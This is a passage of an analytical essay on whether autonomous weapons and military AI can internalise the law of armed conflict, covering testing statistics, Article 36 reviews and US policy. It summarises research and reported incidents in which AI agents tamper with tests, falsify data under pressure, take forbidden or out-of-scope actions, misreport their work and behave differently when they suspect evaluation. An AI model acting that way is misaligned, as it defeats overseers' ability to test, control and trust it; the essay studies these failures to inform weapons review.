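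Their article is mainly about software agents in business and government. It sets robotics aside, though it mentions that government agents might operate military drones. Applying the proposal to weapons makes it harder to settle one of its open questions, which is what an agent should do when the law is unclear. The agent could rely on its own reading, but that might lead it to very unorthodox conclusions. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, yet they note that many rules that bind governments are unlikely ever to reach a court. Most decisions about targets are also unlikely to reach one. Courts have seldom ruled on whether a single strike was disproportionate, so a weapon would have little to base its prediction on.

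A weapon could instead predict what its own army's legal advisers would say. They are available and have experience with real attacks, but the weapon would then adopt one side's reading of the law, including any convenient interpretations. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about concentrated power. If a single judge could change the interpretation for every law-following agent, one mistaken ruling would affect them all at once. Similarly, if a ministry edited the legal text all its weapons relied on, a mistake would reach the whole fleet as quickly as a good correction.

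The proposal would also impose legal duties directly on AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, treats this as the proposal's central innovation and compares it with existing legal arrangements. The law of armed conflict currently has no such category. More than forty scholars discussed the wider proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the discussion without claiming a consensus.

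Weapons could use the technical idea without that legal change. A large language model could help during planning, when there is time to read the rules of engagement, compare them with the Conventions and list the facts that would make an attack unlawful. Lawyers could check the list and turn its clearest items into constraints on the weapon, such as a no-fire area around a clinic. The weapon would then not have to reason about the clinic, but it would depend on a list made before it took off.

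## Check whether the trained rule holds outside training

Developers can easily test a trained system on cases like those in its training, but a commander also needs to know whether it will follow the rule in other conditions. A soldier has internalised a rule if he follows it when nobody is watching, when he is under pressure to break it, and in situations his instructors never mentioned. Researchers have run versions of all these tests on learned systems. Their results on image recognition are directly relevant to targeting. Nearly all the evidence on pressure and on being unobserved comes from general-purpose language models, and only some of it applies to a narrow system that finds targets in images.

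### Features that merely accompany lawful targets

Situations in use nearly always differ somewhat from those in training, which is called distribution shift. It does the most damage when a system has learned to rely on something that merely appeared alongside the targets in training.

Suppose a system has to tell missile launchers from civilian trucks. In the training pictures, 98 percent of the launchers are on dirt tracks and 98 percent of the trucks are on tarmac, because of where the photographers worked. The vehicles are often blurred, so judging by shape alone gives the right answer only 90 percent of the time. The scoring rule rewards the use of any clue that predicts the labels, without specifying which one matters.

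If launchers and trucks are equally common and the two clues err independently, the best-scoring system treats a dirt track as odds of 49 to 1 for a launcher (0.98 ÷ 0.02). It treats a truck-like shape as odds of 9 to 1 against one (0.90 ÷ 0.10). For a vehicle that looks like a truck but stands on a dirt track, the odds of a launcher are

49 ÷ 9 ≈ 5.4 to 1

which is a probability of about 84 percent. The ground outweighs the vehicle. On fresh pictures from the same collection, the system is right 98 percent of the time. In a farming district where everybody drives on dirt tracks, it takes every civilian truck for a launcher.

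Radar specialists have raised this problem with real target data. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) points out that the image patches used to train radar recognition systems show some of the surroundings as well as the ship, vehicle or aircraft. A system might therefore learn features of the surroundings, a possibility that earlier work had overlooked.

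Even without such a coincidence, accuracy falls as conditions change. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested this by gradually altering pictures in ways that should not change their labels. A small ConvNeXt classifier got 92 percent of the unaltered pictures right but only 77 percent of the most altered ones. A large CLIP model, which learns from captioned pictures, fell only from 87 percent to 82. A buyer who compared the two on unaltered pictures would have chosen the model that did worse on the most altered pictures. These figures are averages over many kinds of alteration, so the worst kind could lower accuracy considerably more.

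Newer models that process images and text together were trained on far more varied material, which probably helps. But *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that most benchmarks still test them on everyday photographs, and that models that do well on those may do much worse on unusual images.

### How far good conduct carries over to new tasks

For a language model, the same task in a different setting can be a new situation. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents in 40 simulated workplaces. In two almost identical scenarios, the agent checked whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and reported the result. The models committed serious violations, such as manipulating the data, in 66.7 percent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5 percent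 when it was for a grant renewal. A developer who had tested only the grant scenario would have concluded that the models were honest. Each scenario had at most 24 runs, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Training can also generalise well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one trained for just as long on only the usual data in 44 of 53 evaluations, all of which other people had built for other purposes. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 gains and three declines were statistically significant.

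In a stricter version, the added conversations were only about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception. That is hard to explain if it had learned only a list of approved answers. Its score for not exploiting flawed coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent, a large gain but still a poor result.

A targeting system built on a large language model might therefore learn restraint in some settings and also show it in others. We have less reason to expect this of a small image classifier. The broad tendencies that Jagadeesh and colleagues strengthened probably depend on what a language model has learned from vast amounts of text, and a classifier trained only to label vehicles has had no comparable training.

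### Conduct when nobody seems to be watching

Researchers cannot see how a system behaves when nobody is observing it, so they study whether its behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published the best-known experiment, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, in September 2025. They wanted to reduce covert actions, in which a model hides relevant information, such as a mistake, from the people it works for. They trained models to reason about written principles against such conduct, then tested them in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training.

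After training, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI then changed whether the reasoning treated the situation as a test. Covert actions became rarer when it did and more common when it did not, so the researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested had produced part of the improvement.

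A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of tests, then

true rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − a)

With a measured rate of 0.4 percent, a model that recognised half of the tests would have a true rate of 0.8 percent. If it recognised 90 percent of them, the true rate would be 4 percent. To account for the whole fall from 13 percent, it would have to recognise about 97 percent. So the training probably achieved something real, but the size of the effect is uncertain. (The calculation ignores any tests that o3 had recognised before the training.)

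Nobody can measure *a* just by reading what a model writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the numbers that six openly available models compute while processing a text. From 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, they calculated a direction in these numbers that separates the two cases. They then tested whether the same direction separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

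That is moderate evidence of hidden awareness, because some layers did no better than chance and benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in ways other than being tests. But it supports the warning in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, that a model may be aware of a test even if its output doesn't mention one. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model because its output so often mentioned being tested.

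A model told that it is in real use may still suspect a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given that information still put the probability of a test at 15 to 55 percent, and prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised it further. The paper also suggests that a model that suspects a test may behave worse rather than better if the scenario seems to call for misbehavior.

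In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small coding tasks, each with a written specification and five automatic tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so an honest agent could not pass all five. In half of the runs, the researchers also told the models in the instructions that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

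Across all five models, the auditor's effect was not statistically significant after correction. GPT-5.6 broke the specification or altered the tests in 97 percent of runs without the auditor and 75 percent with one, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly reacted. Kimi K3, which Ozer and Nti added later, did so in 57 of 60 runs without the auditor and 26 of 60 with one. Two Claude models never did so in 240 runs, with or without an auditor. (Claude also helped with the study's code and proofreading, so Ozer and Nti released all their data for others to check.)

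The models' stated reasons were a poor guide to these differences. In a separate questionnaire, GPT-5.6 rejected every dishonest shortcut, nearly always on moral grounds and never for fear of getting caught. DeepSeek and Qwen more often mentioned the risk of getting caught. Yet of the three, only GPT-5.6 behaved noticeably better when an auditor might look, so an officer who relied on the models' answers would have misjudged all of them.

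None of this means that a narrow targeting system would behave well only under inspection. An image classifier with fixed parameters has no goal that deception would serve, and an inspector can affect its output only by appearing in its input. But it may still behave differently on a test range than in combat, because the light, terrain and kinds of vehicle differ. For such a system, the problem of unobserved conduct is mostly another case of distribution shift.

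### Conduct under pressure

Soldiers show less restraint as combat gets heavier. A language model's restraint could also weaken, even though it has no fear or fatigue, because its instructions and surroundings can make breaking the law the easiest way to complete its task.

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) created conflicts of this kind. In one example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a strict rule against flying, but the fastest train arrived five hours late. The agent searched for trains first, found none that would arrive in time, and wrote that it must book a flight "as an exception". Without the signs of urgency, it also found no suitable train but refused to book a flight. GPT-4o respected 71.1 percent of constraints under low pressure and 54.5 percent under high pressure, while achieving its goals more often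 under high pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69.2 to 46.8 percent.

Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting made no real difference to the fall. Hiding the urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the system that made the plans helped somewhat. These are old models, and another language model judged the results, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

Among the 12 newer models that Li and colleagues tested, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. One agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but found only 30 who qualified, so it overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others and called this a correction of data errors. When asked afterwards to judge their own runs, most of the models that had committed violations rated the large majority of those violations as unethical.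 These models broke a rule they could apply when judging, much as combatants in the ICRC's research approved of rules they did not follow.

More capable models are not reliably better. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that capability was largely unrelated to safe conduct under pressure. Li and colleagues found that four of nine product lines got worse from one version to the next, while five improved.

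The kind of pressure matters too. Three models broke the rules in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks. Telling them that they had repeatedly failed raised their violation rate from 68 to 86 percent, but threatening to shut them down had no effect. Ozer and Nti noticed this difference only after their planned analysis. In that analysis, the overall effect of pressure was no longer statistically significant after correction.

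Another result suggests that confusion caused part of the problem. The original instructions told the agents to follow the specification but also said that a task was accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. No model broke the rules in the next 280 runs. But this sentence described exactly the kind of conflict the agents were about to meet, and nobody can write such a sentence for a conflict they have not foreseen.

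A narrow weapon can also yield to a kind of pressure, even if it never reasons in words. In the scoring example from the previous section, a system that sees a man with a 9 percent chance of being a civilian learns to look again, because that brings an expected 8.1 points (0.91 × 10, minus 1 for the second look), against 1 point for attacking at once. If its battery is too low for another pass, then with the same man and the same evidence it can only attack for an expected 1 point or hold fire for 0, so it attacks. Testers would miss this if they always started with a full battery.

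### When the scoring rewards a violation

A system is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Coding tasks with faulty tests are now a standard way to study this. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), GPT-5 exploited the tests in 54.0 percent of one set of impossible tasks. The newer Claude models in that study did so less often than an older one, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) regards the problem reported earlier in Claude as resolved. But it found that other models exploited the tests, or tried to, on 18 of 20 tasks, and that more models tried on the harder ones. A system may therefore never depart from the rule on an easy test range, even if it would in harder conditions.

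The habit can affect other conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which models trained on one narrow form of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, then deceived people or gave harmful advice in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), however, a version of GPT-4o trained to exploit its scoring gave no misaligned answers on the main test, though its internal activity had changed.

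Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a trained rule survives later training that rewards breaking it. A well-taught recruit faces a similar test when a new sergeant praises abuse. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in several stages on a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded the model for harmful answers to requests in a particular form, while still penalising such answers to ordinary requests.

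The original model had no constitution, and its rate of harmful answers to the disguised requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The models with the constitution had reached 60 percent by then and were about level with the original after 120 steps. Continuing to reward obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise, but the rate still reached 65 percent. The rise was delayed about as long in a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm, so the delay did not come from that rule.

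The models with the constitution gave 92 percent of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift blade was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same training, did this for 34 percent of its harmful answers. Moral disengagement in soldiers looks similar from the outside, although the models' arguments may not have caused their answers. Reminding the models of the constitution did not restore their refusals to near the earlier level.

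Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons the constitution gave for its rules. One version gave none, another appealed to the constitution's authority, and a third derived the rules from a value. These differences had little effect on how well the rules held up. Terry and McQuinn had argued that soldiers' restraint lasts longer when it rests on values as well as law, but Khursheed and colleagues found no such advantage in a small model.

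Some effects of the constitution did survive. After the models had learned to exploit coding tasks, they still exploited a different kind of task less than the original model did. Khursheed and colleagues report that the effects of Apollo and OpenAI's anti-scheming training also weakened only slightly under further training, but the further training was meant to improve the model's abilities and did not reward scheming.

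This applies to weapons more directly than the findings about rationalisation, because developers will retrain weapons too. If commanders complain that a system refuses too many lawful attacks, and developers respond by increasing the reward for attacks, they could weaken its restraint without noticing. Each new version would need fresh evidence that the trained rule still holds.

### AI agents that exceeded their authorised scope in 2026

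Similar failures occurred outside controlled experiments in 2026. Ozer and Nti write that OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation in July gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health website without being told to.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation". The model also did not always report accurately what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, and Jain said it was difficult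 to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. The model carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated targets in 29.2 percent of runs, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports. In some runs, the model reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute cautioned that the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation.

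These incidents involved software agents with broad abilities and access to many tools. They provide little evidence about the reliability of a classifier that labels vehicles, because it cannot use tools it wasn't given. They are more relevant to an agent that plans missions, assigns drones or looks for ways around a failed communication link. A written limit on such an agent is weak protection unless something outside the model enforces it.

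### Rules and values inside a model

Interpretability researchers look inside models to try to identify what they represent and whether this affects their behaviour. Heidari and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that was associated with tests. When they pushed some of that activity along the direction, the models wrote more about being tested. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the direction can influence the output.

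*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies something closer to character, an internal "toxic persona" feature that is strongly active in models giving broadly harmful answers. The feature was more active in the GPT-4o version trained to exploit its scoring than in a comparison model, even though neither misbehaved on the main behavioural test. An inspector who could measure the feature would have had a warning that the test did not give. But the feature was less active than in openly harmful models, and its activity alone does not mean a model has misbehaved.

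Neither study looked for a rule such as distinction. Such a rule would be harder to find than a general tendency, because it depends on several facts about a person and on the exceptions that apply. Researchers could start with a simpler check of whether an image classifier responds to the vehicle or to the ground under it. They could swap the backgrounds and trace which internal features change the answer.

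### Evidence of internalisation

One unlawful attack that depends on a low battery or a dirt track is enough to show that a system has not internalised a rule. It is much harder to show from good behaviour that a system has internalised one. Claude Opus 4.7 had no serious violations in the 40 scenarios that Li and colleagues used. If its true failure rate per scenario were *f*, the chance of no failures would be (1 − f)⁴⁰. That chance falls to 2.5 percent when *f* is 8.8 percent, so the result does not rule out failure rates of up to nearly 9 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,700 scenarios without a failure.

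Such a limit also applies only to the kinds of situations the testers sampled. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies what testing a sample of requirements can certify about untested ones, and leaves shared blind spots as a separate problem. If nobody who wrote the training cases or the tests thought of villagers collecting casualties in vans, more tests of the same kind will not help.

Convincing evidence would need to include several kinds of results. In paired scenes like those suggested for the unmarked van, the system should respond only to the legally relevant fact, not to the time left, the likely reward or signs of a test. This should hold in settings that neither the developers nor the testers prepared for, and after the system is retrained for another purpose. Researchers should also be able to find the system's internal representation of that fact, alter it, and correctly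 predict how the behaviour will change.

For a narrow classifier, behaviour alone could justify considerable confidence that it will conform to the rule under known conditions, because it does not assess whether it is being tested. Behaviour could not show that the classifier has internalised the rule, just as a count of successes cannot show that a system is following one. For a language model that may recognise tests, behaviour is weaker evidence even of conformity.

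People do judge from a soldier's behaviour whether he has internalised a rule. If he protects a prisoner at some risk to himself when he thinks he is alone, his comrades reasonably expect him to protect the next one. They can generalise from one act because they know a good deal, from themselves and others, about why people act as they do. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a learned system, so investigators would have to gain it by studying how the system works inside.

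## Test the system before it is fielded

An officer can correct a new soldier for months before sending him on patrol, and can still call him back from it. Corn argues that commanders will have almost no such influence over an autonomous weapon. Before they receive one, they therefore need evidence that it will follow the law, so compliance depends much more on developers, testers and procurement officials than it does when a soldier uses a rifle.

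### Why the decisive check moves to development

For most weapons, legal approval is only a preliminary step. A rifle passes legal review easily, but whether an army uses it lawfully depends on the soldiers who later decide when, where and at whom to fire. Corn compares an autonomous weapon to a replacement soldier sent to the front straight from basic training, whose commander has to rely almost entirely on that training. He adds that even this comparison overrates the weapon, because the replacement starts absorbing his new unit's attitudes and his leaders' example as soon as he arrives.

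Corn sets three conditions for fielding such a weapon. The first is that the command that wants it must define exactly what its "task and purpose" are, a formula he borrows from tactical orders. A unit's task might be to breach an obstacle, and its purpose to let friendly forces reach the enemy. An autonomous weapon's task might be to suppress air defences, or to attack ground forces in a populated area. Fighting among civilians demands far more of the weapon, so a lawyer cannot assess it without knowing its task. Commanders already consider a unit's task when deploying soldiers, and try not to send a unit trained for high-intensity combat on a peacekeeping mission. Corn cites an inquiry into abuse by US soldiers in Kosovo that found fault with their training.

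Corn would also require the state to set national compliance standards and forbid the fielding of any autonomous weapon that does not meet them or cannot be shown to meet them. His remaining condition is a legal review by lawyers who know the law of armed conflict well and have had time to understand the technology. Engineers would have to describe the system in terms that those lawyers can criticise.

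Corn says how to validate such a system is a complex question and sets it aside, so his standards contain no numbers. He may also understate what commanders still control. They choose where and when to release the weapon, and that choice can greatly raise or lower the same weapon's error rate.

### One weapon in two places

Corn contrasts the Phalanx gun with the anti-personnel mine. Neither can recognise a civilian, and both attack whatever triggers them, so each weapon's error rate is the share of its triggers that are not lawful targets. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 fast, low objects approaching a warship are missiles. A gun that fires at all of them attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 times. If half the people who use a footpath are farmers, a mine on that path attacks the wrong target half the time.

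Corn wrote in 2016 that the United States had not joined the ban on anti-personnel mines because it preferred to combine more advanced mines with limits on where and how soldiers may use them. Some of these mines destroy themselves after a relatively short time, so a civilian is less likely to step on one, although they are no better at recognising civilians than older ones.

A learned system is designed to tell fighters from civilians, but its results also depend on where it is used. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99 percent of fighters and 99 percent of civilians. It classifies 10,000 people in a village where 1 percent are fighters, and another 10,000 in an area of heavy fighting where half are.

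| | Village: 1 in 100 is a fighter | Combat area: 1 in 2 is a fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters it marks as fighters | 99 of 100 | 4,950 of 5,000 |
| Civilians it marks as fighters | 99 of 9,900 | 50 of 5,000 |
| Civilians among all those it marks | 99 of 198 (50%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |

In the village, half of the people the classifier marks as fighters are civilians, because civilians so heavily outnumber fighters there. It is much more accurate than the weapon detector that Trabucco and Heller cite, but the result is still unusable.

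A supplier who advertises "99 percent accuracy" has told the buyer very little. In a village where about 99 percent of the people are civilians, a system that labeled everyone a civilian would also be about 99 percent accurate. Reviewers need separate error rates for fighters and civilians, and an estimate of how common each group will be where the army plans to use the weapon.

They can also work backwards from the result they want. If at most 1 percent of the people the system marks in the village should be civilians, it can wrongly mark only about one civilian for every 99 fighters it finds. The village has 9,900 civilians, so the system's error rate on civilians could be no higher than about 1 in 10,000.

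If the system took a second look at everyone it had marked, about 98 fighters and only one civilian would stay marked, provided the new errors were unrelated to the old ones, but they will usually be related. A sickle that resembled a rifle on the first pass will probably resemble one on the next, at least until the light or the angle changes. A different kind of sensor would help more than using the same camera twice.

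### How many clean trials it takes

Testers need many trials to show that a failure rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. Suppose a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 1 percent would do this about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent, but not that it is much lower.

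For clean records in general, the highest failure rate that the testers cannot rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. If the system fails once along the way, the number rises to about 47,000. (At 97.5 percent confidence, the level behind the earlier figure of 3,700 scenarios for a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 37,000 clean trials.)

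The difference matters once an army uses the weapon often. In 500 attacks a month, a failure rate of 1 percent means about five failures a month, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one every 20 months.

Running 30,000 live trials at 20 a day would take more than four years, while a simulator that takes one second for each would finish in under nine hours. Developers will therefore rely heavily on simulation, even though it tests only what its designers thought to include.

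The trials also have to be independent. If 300 recordings show only ten vehicles, and the system's mistakes depend on the vehicle, then testers have in effect run ten trials. Even if the system makes no mistakes in those ten, they cannot rule out that it fails on a quarter of all vehicles. Testers learn more by varying the vehicles, people, weather and terrain than by repeating the same scene.

An enemy will also try to change the conditions from which testers drew their sample. If he discovers that a certain tarpaulin makes the system take an ambulance for an ammunition truck, he can produce that failure whenever it suits him. Testers can prepare for this by employing people to look for failures deliberately. Such a team may find serious faults quickly, but the number it finds does not translate into a failure rate, so an army needs both kinds of test. (With a language model that notices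 it is being tested, even a clean record counts for less.)

### What a weapons review involves

States that have accepted Additional Protocol I must examine new weapons under Article 36. The duty applies "in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon", so it binds buyers as well as producers. The state has to determine whether the weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances" by the Protocol or by any other international rule that binds it. The article does not lay down a procedure, but its wording and the rest of the Protocol suggest a sequence:

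1. Reviewers establish what the weapon is, how it works and how the armed forces intend to use it.
2. They check whether a treaty that binds the state bans or restricts this particular kind of weapon, as the mine ban does.
3. They apply the general prohibitions. Article 35 bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. Article 51 bans attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.
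4. They ask in which circumstances the intended use would still be unlawful. For an autonomous weapon this includes how well it supports distinction, proportionality and precautions, because part of that work no longer falls to a soldier.
5. They approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions, which commanders then receive as limits on its use.

The fourth step is brief for a rifle but makes up most of the work for a weapon trained with machine learning. It depends on the first step, because reviewers can't interpret a percentage from the test range until they know whether the weapon will be used in the village or the combat area.

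A test of accuracy alone would not show whether a weapon's attacks are lawful, as a recent strike illustrates. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then chose the specific target. Investigators who examined the wreckage found software that appeared to use visual recognition, and they believe the target was the propane tanks. If they are right, the software may have done what its developers trained it to do. A test of how reliably it finds propane tanks would have revealed no fault, but the lawfulness of the attack depended on what the station was for and who was likely to be there.

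Article 36 does not specify who should review a weapon, what evidence they need, what error rate is acceptable, or when a modified weapon counts as new. It also does not require states to publish the results. Corn reports that very few states have built a robust review programme. In the decades after the article was adopted, most weapons came from a few countries, and he suspects that buyers assumed the producer had already checked them.

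It has never been legally safe for a state buying a weapon to rely on the producer's review, since each state is responsible for its own. Doing so is even riskier with a learned system. A rifle works much the same in any country, but a classifier trained on one region's vehicles and clothing may do far worse in another. A buyer would have to repeat the tests with local examples, and the producer may refuse to hand over the training data or the earlier results.

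### The US rule and British practice

The United States began reviewing weapons two years before Article 36 existed, although it never joined the Protocol. It has an additional rule for autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to Corn, the 2012 version required designs that let people intervene before a failure caused unacceptable damage, but it did not require error-free operation.

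AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the directive, as revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, the rule can cover both a weapon that a person supervises closely and one that a person only launches. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised guns that defend a crewed ship against sudden attack are exempt from these approvals, which fits Corn's reasoning about the Phalanx.

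The directive may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that it be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

The memorandum requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Repeated trials without failure can support a claim of reliability, but to show robustness, testers have to test the system in conditions its developers did not plan for. The memorandum gives no minimum figure for either. It orders officials to submit standard test methods within 120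 days, for publication "where appropriate", and calls for plans for an AI test range.

US military doctrine is preparing for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the US targeting doctrine, seen by Bloomberg journalists. The revision anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

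Whether a weapon needs the extra US review depends on whether officials count it as autonomous. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the department should update its definitions, because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Outlook India reports that states discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026. The petrol station strike is hard to classify under any definition. Operators chose the place, so a supplier could describe the drone's software as help with aiming, but a critic could point out that the software chose what to hit.

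The United Kingdom is bound by Article 36 but has no separate approval rule like the US directive. Military lawyers review its new weapons at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's think tank. They advise at several stages of procurement, so they can raise a problem while engineers can still redesign the weapon cheaply. The ministry published an outline of the process in 2016 but keeps individual reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much test evidence the lawyers see or what failure rate they have accepted.

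### When the system changes after approval

If engineers put a new fuse in an approved bomb, they know which part changed, and reviewers can concentrate on it. Retraining a learned system can change millions of parameters at once. Suppose a system keeps missing enemy trucks painted white. Developers retrain it on pictures of white trucks, and it now finds them, but it also mistakes more white ambulances for trucks. The 30,000 clean trials were run on the previous version, and the legal approval based on them was for that version too.

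Rerunning all the old trials on every new version takes little effort in a simulator and will catch many new faults. The trials become less informative if developers also train the system on the cases it failed, because it may then pass those cases without having improved on similar ones. Testers should therefore keep some cases secret from the developers and add new ones for each version.

If 200 drones keep learning in the field, each from its own missions, the army will soon have 200 different systems that reviewers have not examined. The drones also lack reliable feedback, because after a real attack the army may never find out who was in the vehicle. An enemy could exploit learning in the field by letting drones see troops get out of civilian buses until the drones learned to treat buses as targets.

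The simplest solution is to keep the parameters fixed while the weapon is in use, collect its recordings, retrain it at a base, and then test and review the new version. Armies that want faster adaptation could let a system adjust to glare or dust but keep the list of permitted targets and the boundaries of the operating area in separate software that learning cannot alter. Even adjusting to glare can affect what the system recognises, so reviewers would have to test the whole range of possible adjustments, or at least its extremes.

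US rules partly cover changes made to a system after it has been tested. The 2023 directive requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, including through machine learning. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That requirement should prevent a supplier from secretly replacing the model inside an approved weapon, but it doesn't specify how much retesting a modification needs.

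Under a more recent US policy, the armed services will not repeat a safety review of the same counter-drone system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". The quotation comes from *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of an announcement by the renamed defence department. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo on 28 September 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November. The policy covers only counter-drone equipment, much of which does not use machine learning, and it concerns safety reviews rather than legal ones.

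The threshold is reasonable for a gun with a new mounting but circular for a learned system, because officials may be unable to tell whether retraining has created a new risk until they have tested the new version. They could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which changes in measured performance would automatically trigger another legal review, such as any rise in the rate at which the system marks civilians as fighters.

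The same memo also speeds up legal reviews. Lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must give a signed explanation when they reject a request. They should also treat delay as a risk and use approvals that other services have already given. This may be sensible for a system that shoots at drones over an empty training area, since soldiers can die while waiting for it. But lawyers cannot commission thousands of trials in 10 days, so their conclusions will depend on the tests submitted with the request. Reusing another service's approval is also riskier if the new site has more birds, hobby drones or light aircraft than the old one, because the same system would choose more wrong targets.

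### Language models in simulated conflicts

Armed forces are also acquiring language models to help plan operations. These models need different tests because they may propose whole courses of action, not just targets. Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are working on one such US project, Thunderforge, which is meant to draft plans and orders and try them out in simulated wars under human oversight.

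Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in such a role. The models acted for nations in 90 simulations of crises that developed over many turns, set in three regions. Drinkall used the models as their companies had released them, without any military training.

The civilian target rate measures how often a model targets civilian objects. The dual-use target rate does the same for objects that serve both civilian and military purposes, such as some power stations. Drinkall also adapted a measure from military doctrine, the non-combatant casualty value, which represents the civilian casualties associated with a strike. Its average and maximum over a simulation indicate how much civilian harm a model tolerated.

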